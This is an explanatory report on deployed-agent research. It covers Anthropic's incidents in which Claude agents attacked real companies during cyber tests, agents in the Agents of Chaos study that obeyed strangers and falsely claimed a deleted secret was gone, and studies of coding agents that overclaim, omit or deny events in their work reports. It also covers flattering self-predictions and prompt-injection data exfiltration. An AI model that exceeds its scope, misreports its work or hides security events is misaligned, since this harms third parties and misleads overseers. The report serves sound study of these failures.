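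Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of the test environment. By Anthropic's account, they used a connection that was already open, and none deliberately tried to escape. The agents' permissions included internet access from the start, although nobody had intended this. Nolan also quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who was concerned that nobody seemed to be monitoring the tests in real time. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring, or checking every connection beforehand, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

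The three models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. In two of those runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that if the internet was real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, which was the correct year. It later published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model treated everything it reached as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real and unrelated to the exercise.

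The research model was also the newest of the three, but Anthropic cautioned that it would need more testing to be confident that newer models behave better, since these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. In a longer analysis on 9 September, Anthropic reported replaying the research model's run from the point where it had recognised a real company. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original stop may have been lucky. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs.

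### How much a sentence in the prompt can change

None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. To see what difference such a limit would have made, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended on how recently the model had received the message:

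| Position of the message | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next step | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No message | 0% |

So text can change an agent's behaviour a lot without changing its access. The replays began when the model was already misbehaving, and it might obey more reliably if it had the restriction from the start. But even a restriction that works 90% of the time is weak protection for an agent that runs for many hours. If the agent had ten independent opportunities to break the restriction, it would obey every time in only about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In July Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. In September it put more weight on access and wrote that it believed the incidents would not have happened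 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The agents also lacked a way to give up, which would have helped. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave the exercise. It couldn't, so it looked for other ways to finish and got into a stranger's machine. The research model's target had also gone offline before the model looked elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed that run with instructions on how to end a broken task, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering the failure.

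Correcting the statement about the internet might not have been enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

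Most of the detail on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people interpret them. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. METR published a report on Anthropic in November 2026, but it is about the company's research, not the incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

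### Agents with a shell and few restrictions

*Agents of Chaos* deliberately gave six agents broad access to find out what would go wrong, whereas Anthropic had given its agents internet access by mistake. The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, and most had an email account. The agents had unrestricted use of a shell, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on their tools. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often they occur.

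OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions in files, which it adds to the model's input on every turn. The agents could edit these files, so a system prompt is less useful as evidence, because the model may no longer be reading what the deployer wrote. With a shell, an agent can also extend its reach on its machine, and some of these agents installed software or wrote small programs to get round obstacles. They could not turn a read-only calendar token into one that allows changes, because Google's servers enforce that limit. Limits that a deployer sets outside the agent's machine are therefore more dependable than limits inside it.

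One of the case studies shows that a list of tools can be a poor guide to an agent's reach. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but after some persuasion it did something far more drastic and reset its whole email set-up on its own machine. It lost access to its mail and claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

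Shapira and colleagues describe the general problem using a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined subtasks on its own. At level 3 it can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The researchers judge that their agents took actions appropriate to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, with only a level 2 understanding of what they were doing. The system prompts did not make up for this limited understanding. The deployer names the agent's owner in the prompt, but the model cannot verify who is giving it orders, and the agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them. One such person obtained a list of 124 emails.

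Yet the agents made little use of their independence. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and can also run tasks at set times. An agent could use either feature to pursue a goal for days without a human, but these agents rarely or never did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. This may be partly because the scheduling features were unreliable during the study, though the researchers saw no unprompted use of them even after repairing the set-up.

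### The deployer's intent and the model's beliefs

A system prompt is good evidence of what the deployer wanted, even though it is poor evidence of what an agent can reach. Anthropic's line telling the model it had no internet access strongly suggests that Anthropic meant the tests to be sealed off and that the open connection was a mistake. An investigator who had only the network settings could not tell whether the connection was open by mistake or on purpose. Deployers sometimes write things they know to be untrue, as when they tell a model in a test that it works for a made-up company, but the prompt still shows how they wanted the model to behave.

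The prompt also shows what the model was told at the start, which can explain actions that otherwise look senseless. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated 72% of its tool results as part of a simulation and only about 1% as clear signs of the real internet. Anthropic then showed the same results to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context, and the copies classed 79% of them as coming from real systems. The missing context included both the false prompt and hundreds of the model's own earlier steps, so the comparison does not show how much of the error came from the prompt.

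It is harder to establish what a model believes later in a run. In July Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated versions of the AISI tests. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model may therefore act as it does because it believes a false statement in its prompt, or it may only use that statement as an excuse.

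### Checking a prompt against an agent's permissions

A deployer can find most mismatches by going through the prompt line by line and listing every power it claims or denies. For each one, someone looks up the tools, credentials and settings that determine the real answer, and then tries the action in a way that cannot hurt anyone. For the online shop's support agent, the list might begin like this:

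| Line in the prompt | What to look up | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| "You may only read customer records" | The account's rights in the customer database | Try to edit a dummy customer's record |
| "You can refund orders up to £50" | Whether a refund tool exists, and its limit | Refund £1, then £51, on test orders |
| "You have no internet access" | Firewall settings on every machine the agent can use | Request a page from a server the shop owns |
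| "Ask a manager before closing an account" | Whether software waits for the manager's approval | Try to close a dummy account and leave the approval request unanswered |

The tester should use the agent's own credentials but send the requests without going through the model, because a refusal by the model could look like a lack of access. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Jarvis repeatedly declined to alter stored emails, citing technical constraints among its reasons. But it shared storage with the mail server, and Shapira and colleagues regard the edit as technically possible. A tester who only asked Jarvis to make the edit could have wrongly concluded that it lacked permission.

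Where the test starts also matters. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent got online through other machines in the exercise, so a test from the agent's own machine alone could have missed the open connection. A successful test proves that the agent has access, but a failed test rules out only the route tested, which is weak reassurance if the agent has a shell.

Permissions that look safe alone can be dangerous together. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against combining sensitive data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send messages outside the company in one agent, because a stranger's hidden instructions could then lead the agent to send the data out. The shop's support agent needs to read customers' emails and look up their orders, so the shop might let it reply only to the address on the order.

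If the tester can edit the dummy customer's record, the shop should remove the account's permission to edit rather than write a firmer sentence in the prompt. If the £1 refund fails because there is no refund tool, the shop can either connect one or delete the promise. It should rerun the tests whenever anyone changes the agent's tools, credentials or network settings, since the prompt won't show those changes unless someone updates it.

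## Can a model say accurately how it behaves and what sways it?

The invented lender's credit adviser would probably say at both branches that it advises and the officer decides. It can copy this from its system prompt, in which case asking the model tells the lender no more than reading the prompt would. If the prompt is false, as Anthropic's line about the internet was, the answer may be false too. A model can also draw on general knowledge from the text about AI systems in its training data. It can then state that AI assistants tend to agree with their users without having any information about itself in particular. Or it might have some access to its own workings, which researchers call introspection or privileged access. Only then could it report things that an outsider with the same documents could not.

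It is hard to tell from a model's answer about itself whether the answer came from introspection or from clues in the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that determines how randomly it picks each word. When Song and colleagues gave a different model the same prompt and sentence, it inferred the temperature just as well, so the text contained enough clues to identify the temperature without introspection.

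### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to behaviour that matters more to deployers. They used nine evaluations and twelve model entries from six companies. Six entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

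Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under a range of conditions. In one, the model answers an exam question correctly, the user insists on a different answer, and the researchers record how often the model gives in for each exam subject. In another, the model plays an airline's customer service agent, and a customer demands a change that the airline's policy forbids. The software doesn't block the change, so whether it goes through depends on the model. Others cover blackmail, lying under pressure, and discrimination in decisions such as loans.

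The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured ones. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 that the predictions did not track behaviour at all. They also collected predictions from sources that had no inside view of the model:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured rates |
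|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after seeing the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test items | +0.28 |
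| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the same items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Direct self-report was close to useless. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject. Predictions improved when models saw the exact items, but the correlation was still only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in rates.

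### Why the question about AI agents in general is decisive

The models did just as well when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do. The result was +0.28 for that question and +0.24 when the models were asked about themselves, a difference within the margin of error. If the models had useful private information about themselves, they should have done better when asked about themselves. They didn't, so the useful part of their answers was probably general knowledge.

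A model might answer a question about agents in general by working out what it would do itself, so its answers about agents in general and about itself would both contain self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour. If a model has private knowledge of itself, its answers should match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. The models' answers about themselves correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Rewording the instructions to remove "you" did not change the result.

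The control would prove little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing private to know. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the other models' average, and *c* the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation that is specific to the model as

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

For accuracy on exam questions, *r* is about 98% of *c* and the share is only 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. On the airline's policy evaluation the share reaches about 0.97, so self-knowledge could make the most difference there. The question about the model itself did better on that evaluation, with a correlation of +0.11 against −0.09 for the question about agents in general. For how often the agent hands the customer over to a person, the correlations were +0.22 and +0.02. These differences might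 be a trace of self-knowledge, but each correlation rests on only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well (+0.24 and +0.21). The models also saw only the opening of each airline conversation, which makes a long exchange hard to predict.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones. The 95% interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. The researchers also could not rule out that some models recognised the tests and behaved unusually well in them.

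### The flattering bias

Models usually made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The gap was still 9 points when the models could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

Part of the gap may come from how models interpret the question. When asked "would you?", a model often states a policy, such as "I would not", and predicts exactly zero, but when asked about a typical assistant, it estimates a frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 27% of paired answers were zero for the model itself and above zero for agents in general, while 3% were the reverse. Blandfort and Pawar added their comparison of the two levels after seeing the test results, so it is weaker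 evidence than the analyses they had planned. But they had predicted in advance that models would understate harmful behaviour, and the models did.

A deployer who asks an agent whether it would break a refund policy will therefore tend to get a reassuring answer from any agent. Measured violation rates from a similar model would be a better guide. If no measurements exist, Blandfort and Pawar suggest showing the model the actual cases and asking about AI agents in general.

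### A model that avoids butter but can't say so

Models can fail in a different way when asked which rules they follow. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. He tried two methods, one that trained the model to imitate recipes in which he had replaced the five ingredients and another that rewarded it for leaving them out. He then tested it on 100 dishes that were not in the training data.

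Before training, the model left out all five ingredients for 4% of the dishes. After training by either imitation or reward, it did so for about 90%. But when Agarwal asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five per dish after imitation and 0.07 after training by reward, compared with 0.48 before training.

The fall is less informative than it looks, because the untrained model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 did not reflect knowledge of a rule, and many dishes would never contain all five ingredients anyway. It is more striking that the trained model could barely name the ingredients it so consistently avoided. Agarwal thinks that training suppressed the words themselves. The model also became worse at saying what a professional chef would use. It included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of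 dishes before training, but for only 36% after training by imitation and 14% after training by reward. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not help.

The model could still describe its behaviour when Agarwal asked instead which ingredients it would personally use. Its answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based only on how often it avoided each ingredient. An auditor who asks a model to list its restrictions may therefore learn less than one who asks what it would do in a particular case. Agarwal tested only one small model on harmless cooking rules, so the results don't establish that larger models lose track of safety rules in the same way.

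### Predicting a single answer

Other experiments offer more support for self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict small features of their own answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even, without writing the answer first. They then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, both models should predict the first model's behaviour about equally well.

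Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training data did not close the gap. Researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, without training it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

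*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can just because the two differ, for example in their training data. Testing each pair in both directions rules out the possibility that one model is simply better at prediction, but each could still be better suited to its own patterns. Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences, and found that models had no advantage in judging themselves.

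The advantage in self-prediction that Binder and colleagues found also disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", a question closer to a deployer's concerns. After training on this task, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. Models also could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character, better than by guessing the most common answer.

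### Learned habits and the weights behind a choice

Models can sometimes describe habits they learned in training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. Other models in the same work learned to write insecure code and could then state, "The code I write is insecure." These models could put the pattern into words as well as imitate it. But an outsider who read the training examples could probably have described the pattern too, so such reports can be accurate even if a model has no privileged access to its own workings.

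In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report what sways their decisions. They trained models on example decisions that followed randomly generated weights for each factor. A model judging loan applications, for instance, might learn to give income twice as much weight as length of employment. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense or general knowledge about AI, yet they reported them accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to weights the models had before the experiment.

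This is the most relevant positive result for anyone who wants to know why a system makes its recommendations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that the controls against guessing were strong. Both they and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have stored a description of its weights during training instead of observing them as it decides. A stored description is still useful while it is correct, but it could become outdated if the deployer later trains the model on new decisions.

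### Planting a concept inside the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic tested introspection by directly changing a model's internal state. He recorded the pattern of activity inside the model when it processed a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection, named the right concept, and noticed the injection before mentioning the word.

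Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective setting. It never claimed to notice an injected concept in 100 trials without one, so its successes were not lucky guesses. The injections also did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and warns that the model may have invented details in its reports, such as how the injected thought felt. When he did not explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

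In another experiment, Lindsey tested how a model judges whether it meant to do something. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response and asked about it, and the model called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model seemed to use its earlier internal state to judge what it had intended, and someone who changed that state could make it claim an action it had not chosen.

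Singh and colleagues question what the models were detecting. Outsiders have no access to Claude's internal activity, so they used models whose weights are public. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they did not change its internal state. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also often reported an injection in the new condition. Even when "the text was manipulated" was a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. This suggests that they noticed something odd without knowing where it came from.

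In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald make the related argument that models can detect something unusual but cannot identify the injected concept. Opus 4.1 did name the right concept in its successful trials, so the criticism may apply less to Claude than to other models. Either way, noticing a disturbance doesn't show that a model can explain why one applicant was refused.

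### Does written reasoning reveal what drove an answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deployer may read this text as an account of what swayed the answer. Researchers can test whether it is accurate by asking a question with and without a hint. They see whether the hint changes the answer, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models used hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer came first in every multiple-choice example in the prompt, and the models began to favour the first option.

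An omission in the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a factor had no effect. Suppose the lender's adviser writes that it recommends refusal because of low income and two missed payments, but the file also contains a branch manager's note calling the applicant "difficult". The explanation may be sensible and still leave out a factor that changed the recommendation. To find out whether the note had an effect, the lender could remove it and rerun the file. *Did the Model Use That?* tested pieces of information in the same way.

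A model may also mention a factor that didn't affect its answer. Written reasoning may be more informative on problems that the model can't solve without it, because the later steps then depend on the earlier ones. Even then, it shows only the influences that the model writes down.

### One answer or a general tendency

Many of these findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their answer to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked them how often they behave in certain ways across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training with newer models to test whether getting better at predicting single answers makes these general self-reports more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting single answers, but the correlation between its general self-reports and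 its behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed much the same pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation they have not tested. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity may already contain information about the answer it is going to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. But a rate across thousands of situations isn't present in the model's activity at any one moment, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

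They also tried to teach four models such facts directly by training each on records of its own answers. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved. Llama's behaviour shifted about five times as much as Gemma's, so the trained Llama was partly describing how it had behaved before training. Most of the improvement was limited to the kind of question used in training.

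This is harder to reconcile with Plunkett and colleagues' results, because a set of weights also governs many decisions, and training did help their models report weights that the researchers had not put there. Perhaps a few fixed weights are easier to learn than the rate at which an agent gives in to an angry customer. Running both tests on the same models would help settle this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Conditions have so far been unfavourable when a deployer asks about an agent's general conduct.

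### What the adviser would still not know

Suppose the lender's credit adviser knew its own tendencies perfectly. It could state how often it recommends refusal, how much a missed payment counts, and which notes in a file sway it. It would give the same answers in Branch A and Branch B, because the model and its prompt are the same in both, even though the two officers treat its recommendations very differently.

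In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the model might be able to report *e*, how often it is well informed, but it couldn't work out *E*, how often the officer has studied the case herself, so it couldn't report how much real authority it has in either branch.

The lender could add each branch's override rate to the model's prompt or give the model access to past decisions. The model could then report how often officers depart from its recommendations, but so could anyone else with the same records.

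## Do agents' reports of their work match the record?

An agent that has just finished a task should be able to describe it without introspection, because its tool calls and their results are usually still in its input. Writing an accurate report should therefore be easier than predicting its own behaviour, which models do badly. These reports matter because a developer who hands a coding task to an agent and comes back an hour later may read little except the closing message.

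Researchers can test agents' reports against the action log because the model writes the report, while the surrounding software records each tool call as the agent makes it. Comparing the two can expose three faults: omission (leaving out something the agent did), overclaiming (asserting work the agent didn't do or a result it didn't establish), and false denial (stating that something didn't happen when it did).

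### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from a public collection called SWE-chat and contain 355,942 tool calls. The researchers split each closing message into claims and matched each claim to at most one logged action. They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

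omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to) / (all logged actions).

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. If each claim matched a different action, omission, the share of actions missing from the report, would be 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93. Mean omission across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

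A report with a high omission score might still contain what its reader most needs to know. A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log. The score also gives every action equal weight, so an unmentioned file search counts as much as an unmentioned deletion. Only about 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A report that covered only those would have an omission score close to 1.

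Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability by giving a model only the report, asking it to list the types of action the report implied, and comparing this list with the log. The mean F1 score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 means nothing on the list was correct. A low score is weak evidence that a report is misleading, because brevity limits this score too. If a flawless report leads the model to list four actions out of 59, all correctly, F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13.

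The omission rate hardly varied with how well the session went. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reader can't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign, because reports of successful work are about equally incomplete.

### Drift towards the plan

Many agents state a plan before they start, which can be compared with the log of what they did. On average, 36% of the planned steps did not appear in the log in the planned order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether an agent's report was closer to the plan or to the log. They took the sequence of action types that the report implies, calculated the share that appears in order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appears in order in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan.

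The median score was zero, so reports had no general tendency to follow the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. When agents departed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. For example, an agent that planned to edit a file and run the tests might skip the tests and still write a report that resembled "edited, then tested".

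Part of this trend follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains anything the report shares with the plan, so the score cannot be above zero. The further an agent departs from its plan, the higher the score can go. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, but it doesn't remove this built-in link. The drift may well be real, but the correlation probably overstates it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that their result isn't evidence of intent or of reports being wrong about outcomes.

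### A check that failed

The researchers also tried to count false claims, which omission and drift don't measure. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple text matching couldn't link to it. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 56% of the claims, for a kappa of only 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, and the researchers 36%.

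Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall result that 35% of claims had no support in the log. Because the model counted some unsupported claims as supported, the real share is probably higher. The same model supplied some of the matches behind the omission figure, but false matches would lower that figure, so this error can't have inflated it.

In one hand-checked case of an unsupported claim, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running them. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project, when it had only looked up existing records.

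### Claims to have read every file

It is easier to check whether an agent opened a file than whether a log supports a sentence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore compared agents' reports with the files they had opened. They asked agents to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's input at once. The software counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. A language model then judged how each report described its coverage, using a list of the files the agent had and hadn't read.

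The researchers tested twelve models in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. They call an incomplete run misleading if the report claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. The results for three of the models show how much this behaviour varies:

| Outcome | All twelve models | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
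| Read every file | 32.1% | 39% | 18% | 22% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 25% | 20% | 3% |
| Left files unread and did not disclose it | 18.7% | 0% | 54% | 31% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 36% | 8% | 44% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.4% | 59% | 76% | 96% |

The misleading share ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for Luna. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim but usually did not mention the gap, which could leave a reader with much the same impression.

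Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that skipped files missed more of them. Agents that read every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers at least knew about the gap.

In a separate experiment with six models, having the agent divide the work among subagents increased the number of complete reviews. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of reports on still-incomplete reviews were misleading.

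These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agent work in general. The researchers made the file sets large and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against it.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that make the work look finished. If a grader sees only the report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 94% of incomplete runs. Their explanation is plausible,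 but the experiment did not test it.

### Overstated success in ordinary work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked at what agents get wrong when nobody has designed a test for them. They began with SWE-chat sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four types, with a few claims counting under more than one:

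| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent names one audio component as the cause of a silence without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old version |

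Most of these reports contained a good deal of truth. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository really had merged the code, and the code had passed 225 tests. A developer who spot-checked the tests would have found no problem with them and might have accepted the work.

Cases that begin with a complaint can't show how common the problem is, so the researchers also sampled 435 reports at random. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Unfaithful claims include those that go beyond the agent's evidence, some of which may have turned out to be true, and a long report counts even if it contains only one unfaithful claim. So the result doesn't mean that 37% of reports were false overall.

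In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. The agent had inaccurately reported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false, and it excludes false claims that nobody noticed. The share grew over time, while the overall rate of such episodes fell. About 28% of the sessions came from SWE-chat, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, as did Yang, He and colleagues, so the three studies are not fully independent.

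Reports of failure seem more reliable than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build or improve other agents. It found nine reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. With so few reports, the true error rate for admissions could be above 10%, but the pattern fits the idea that training rewards the appearance of success.

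The records often contain enough to catch these errors. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the agent's earlier actions, guided by the four types of error. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers just asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. They scored both methods against their own labels, so any mistakes that the labels and the detector share would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

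### Silence and denial after a security failure

Some events leave no obvious trace in the action log. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) hid a file in an agent's workspace and gave it the same name as a standard component of the Python programming language. When the agent ran an ordinary program there, Python could load the planted file instead of the real one. The planted file did the component's normal job, so the task succeeded, but it also ran extra code. That code only wrote a harmless marker file, but an attacker's code could have stolen data.

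The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models, but only 13 of those 62 final reports mentioned the security issue. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent noted a risk in its own text at some point, so at least 33 of the 49 reports that omitted the issue came from agents that had noticed a risk. The models may have treated the strange file as irrelevant to their task, which was to process some data.

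Three of the 13 reports that did mention the issue denied that the code had run, but independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. The researchers knew this because they logged the agent's commands and monitored the files from outside its environment. Someone who inspected only the workspace afterwards could have been misled, because the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker in ten trials.

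### Counter-evidence from damaged databases

The best evidence that agents don't often misreport their work comes from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). The researchers gave small open models access to the databases of an invented shop and set them tasks, such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data, that contained hazards. Software compared each database before and after the trial, so measuring the damage did not rely on the agent's account.

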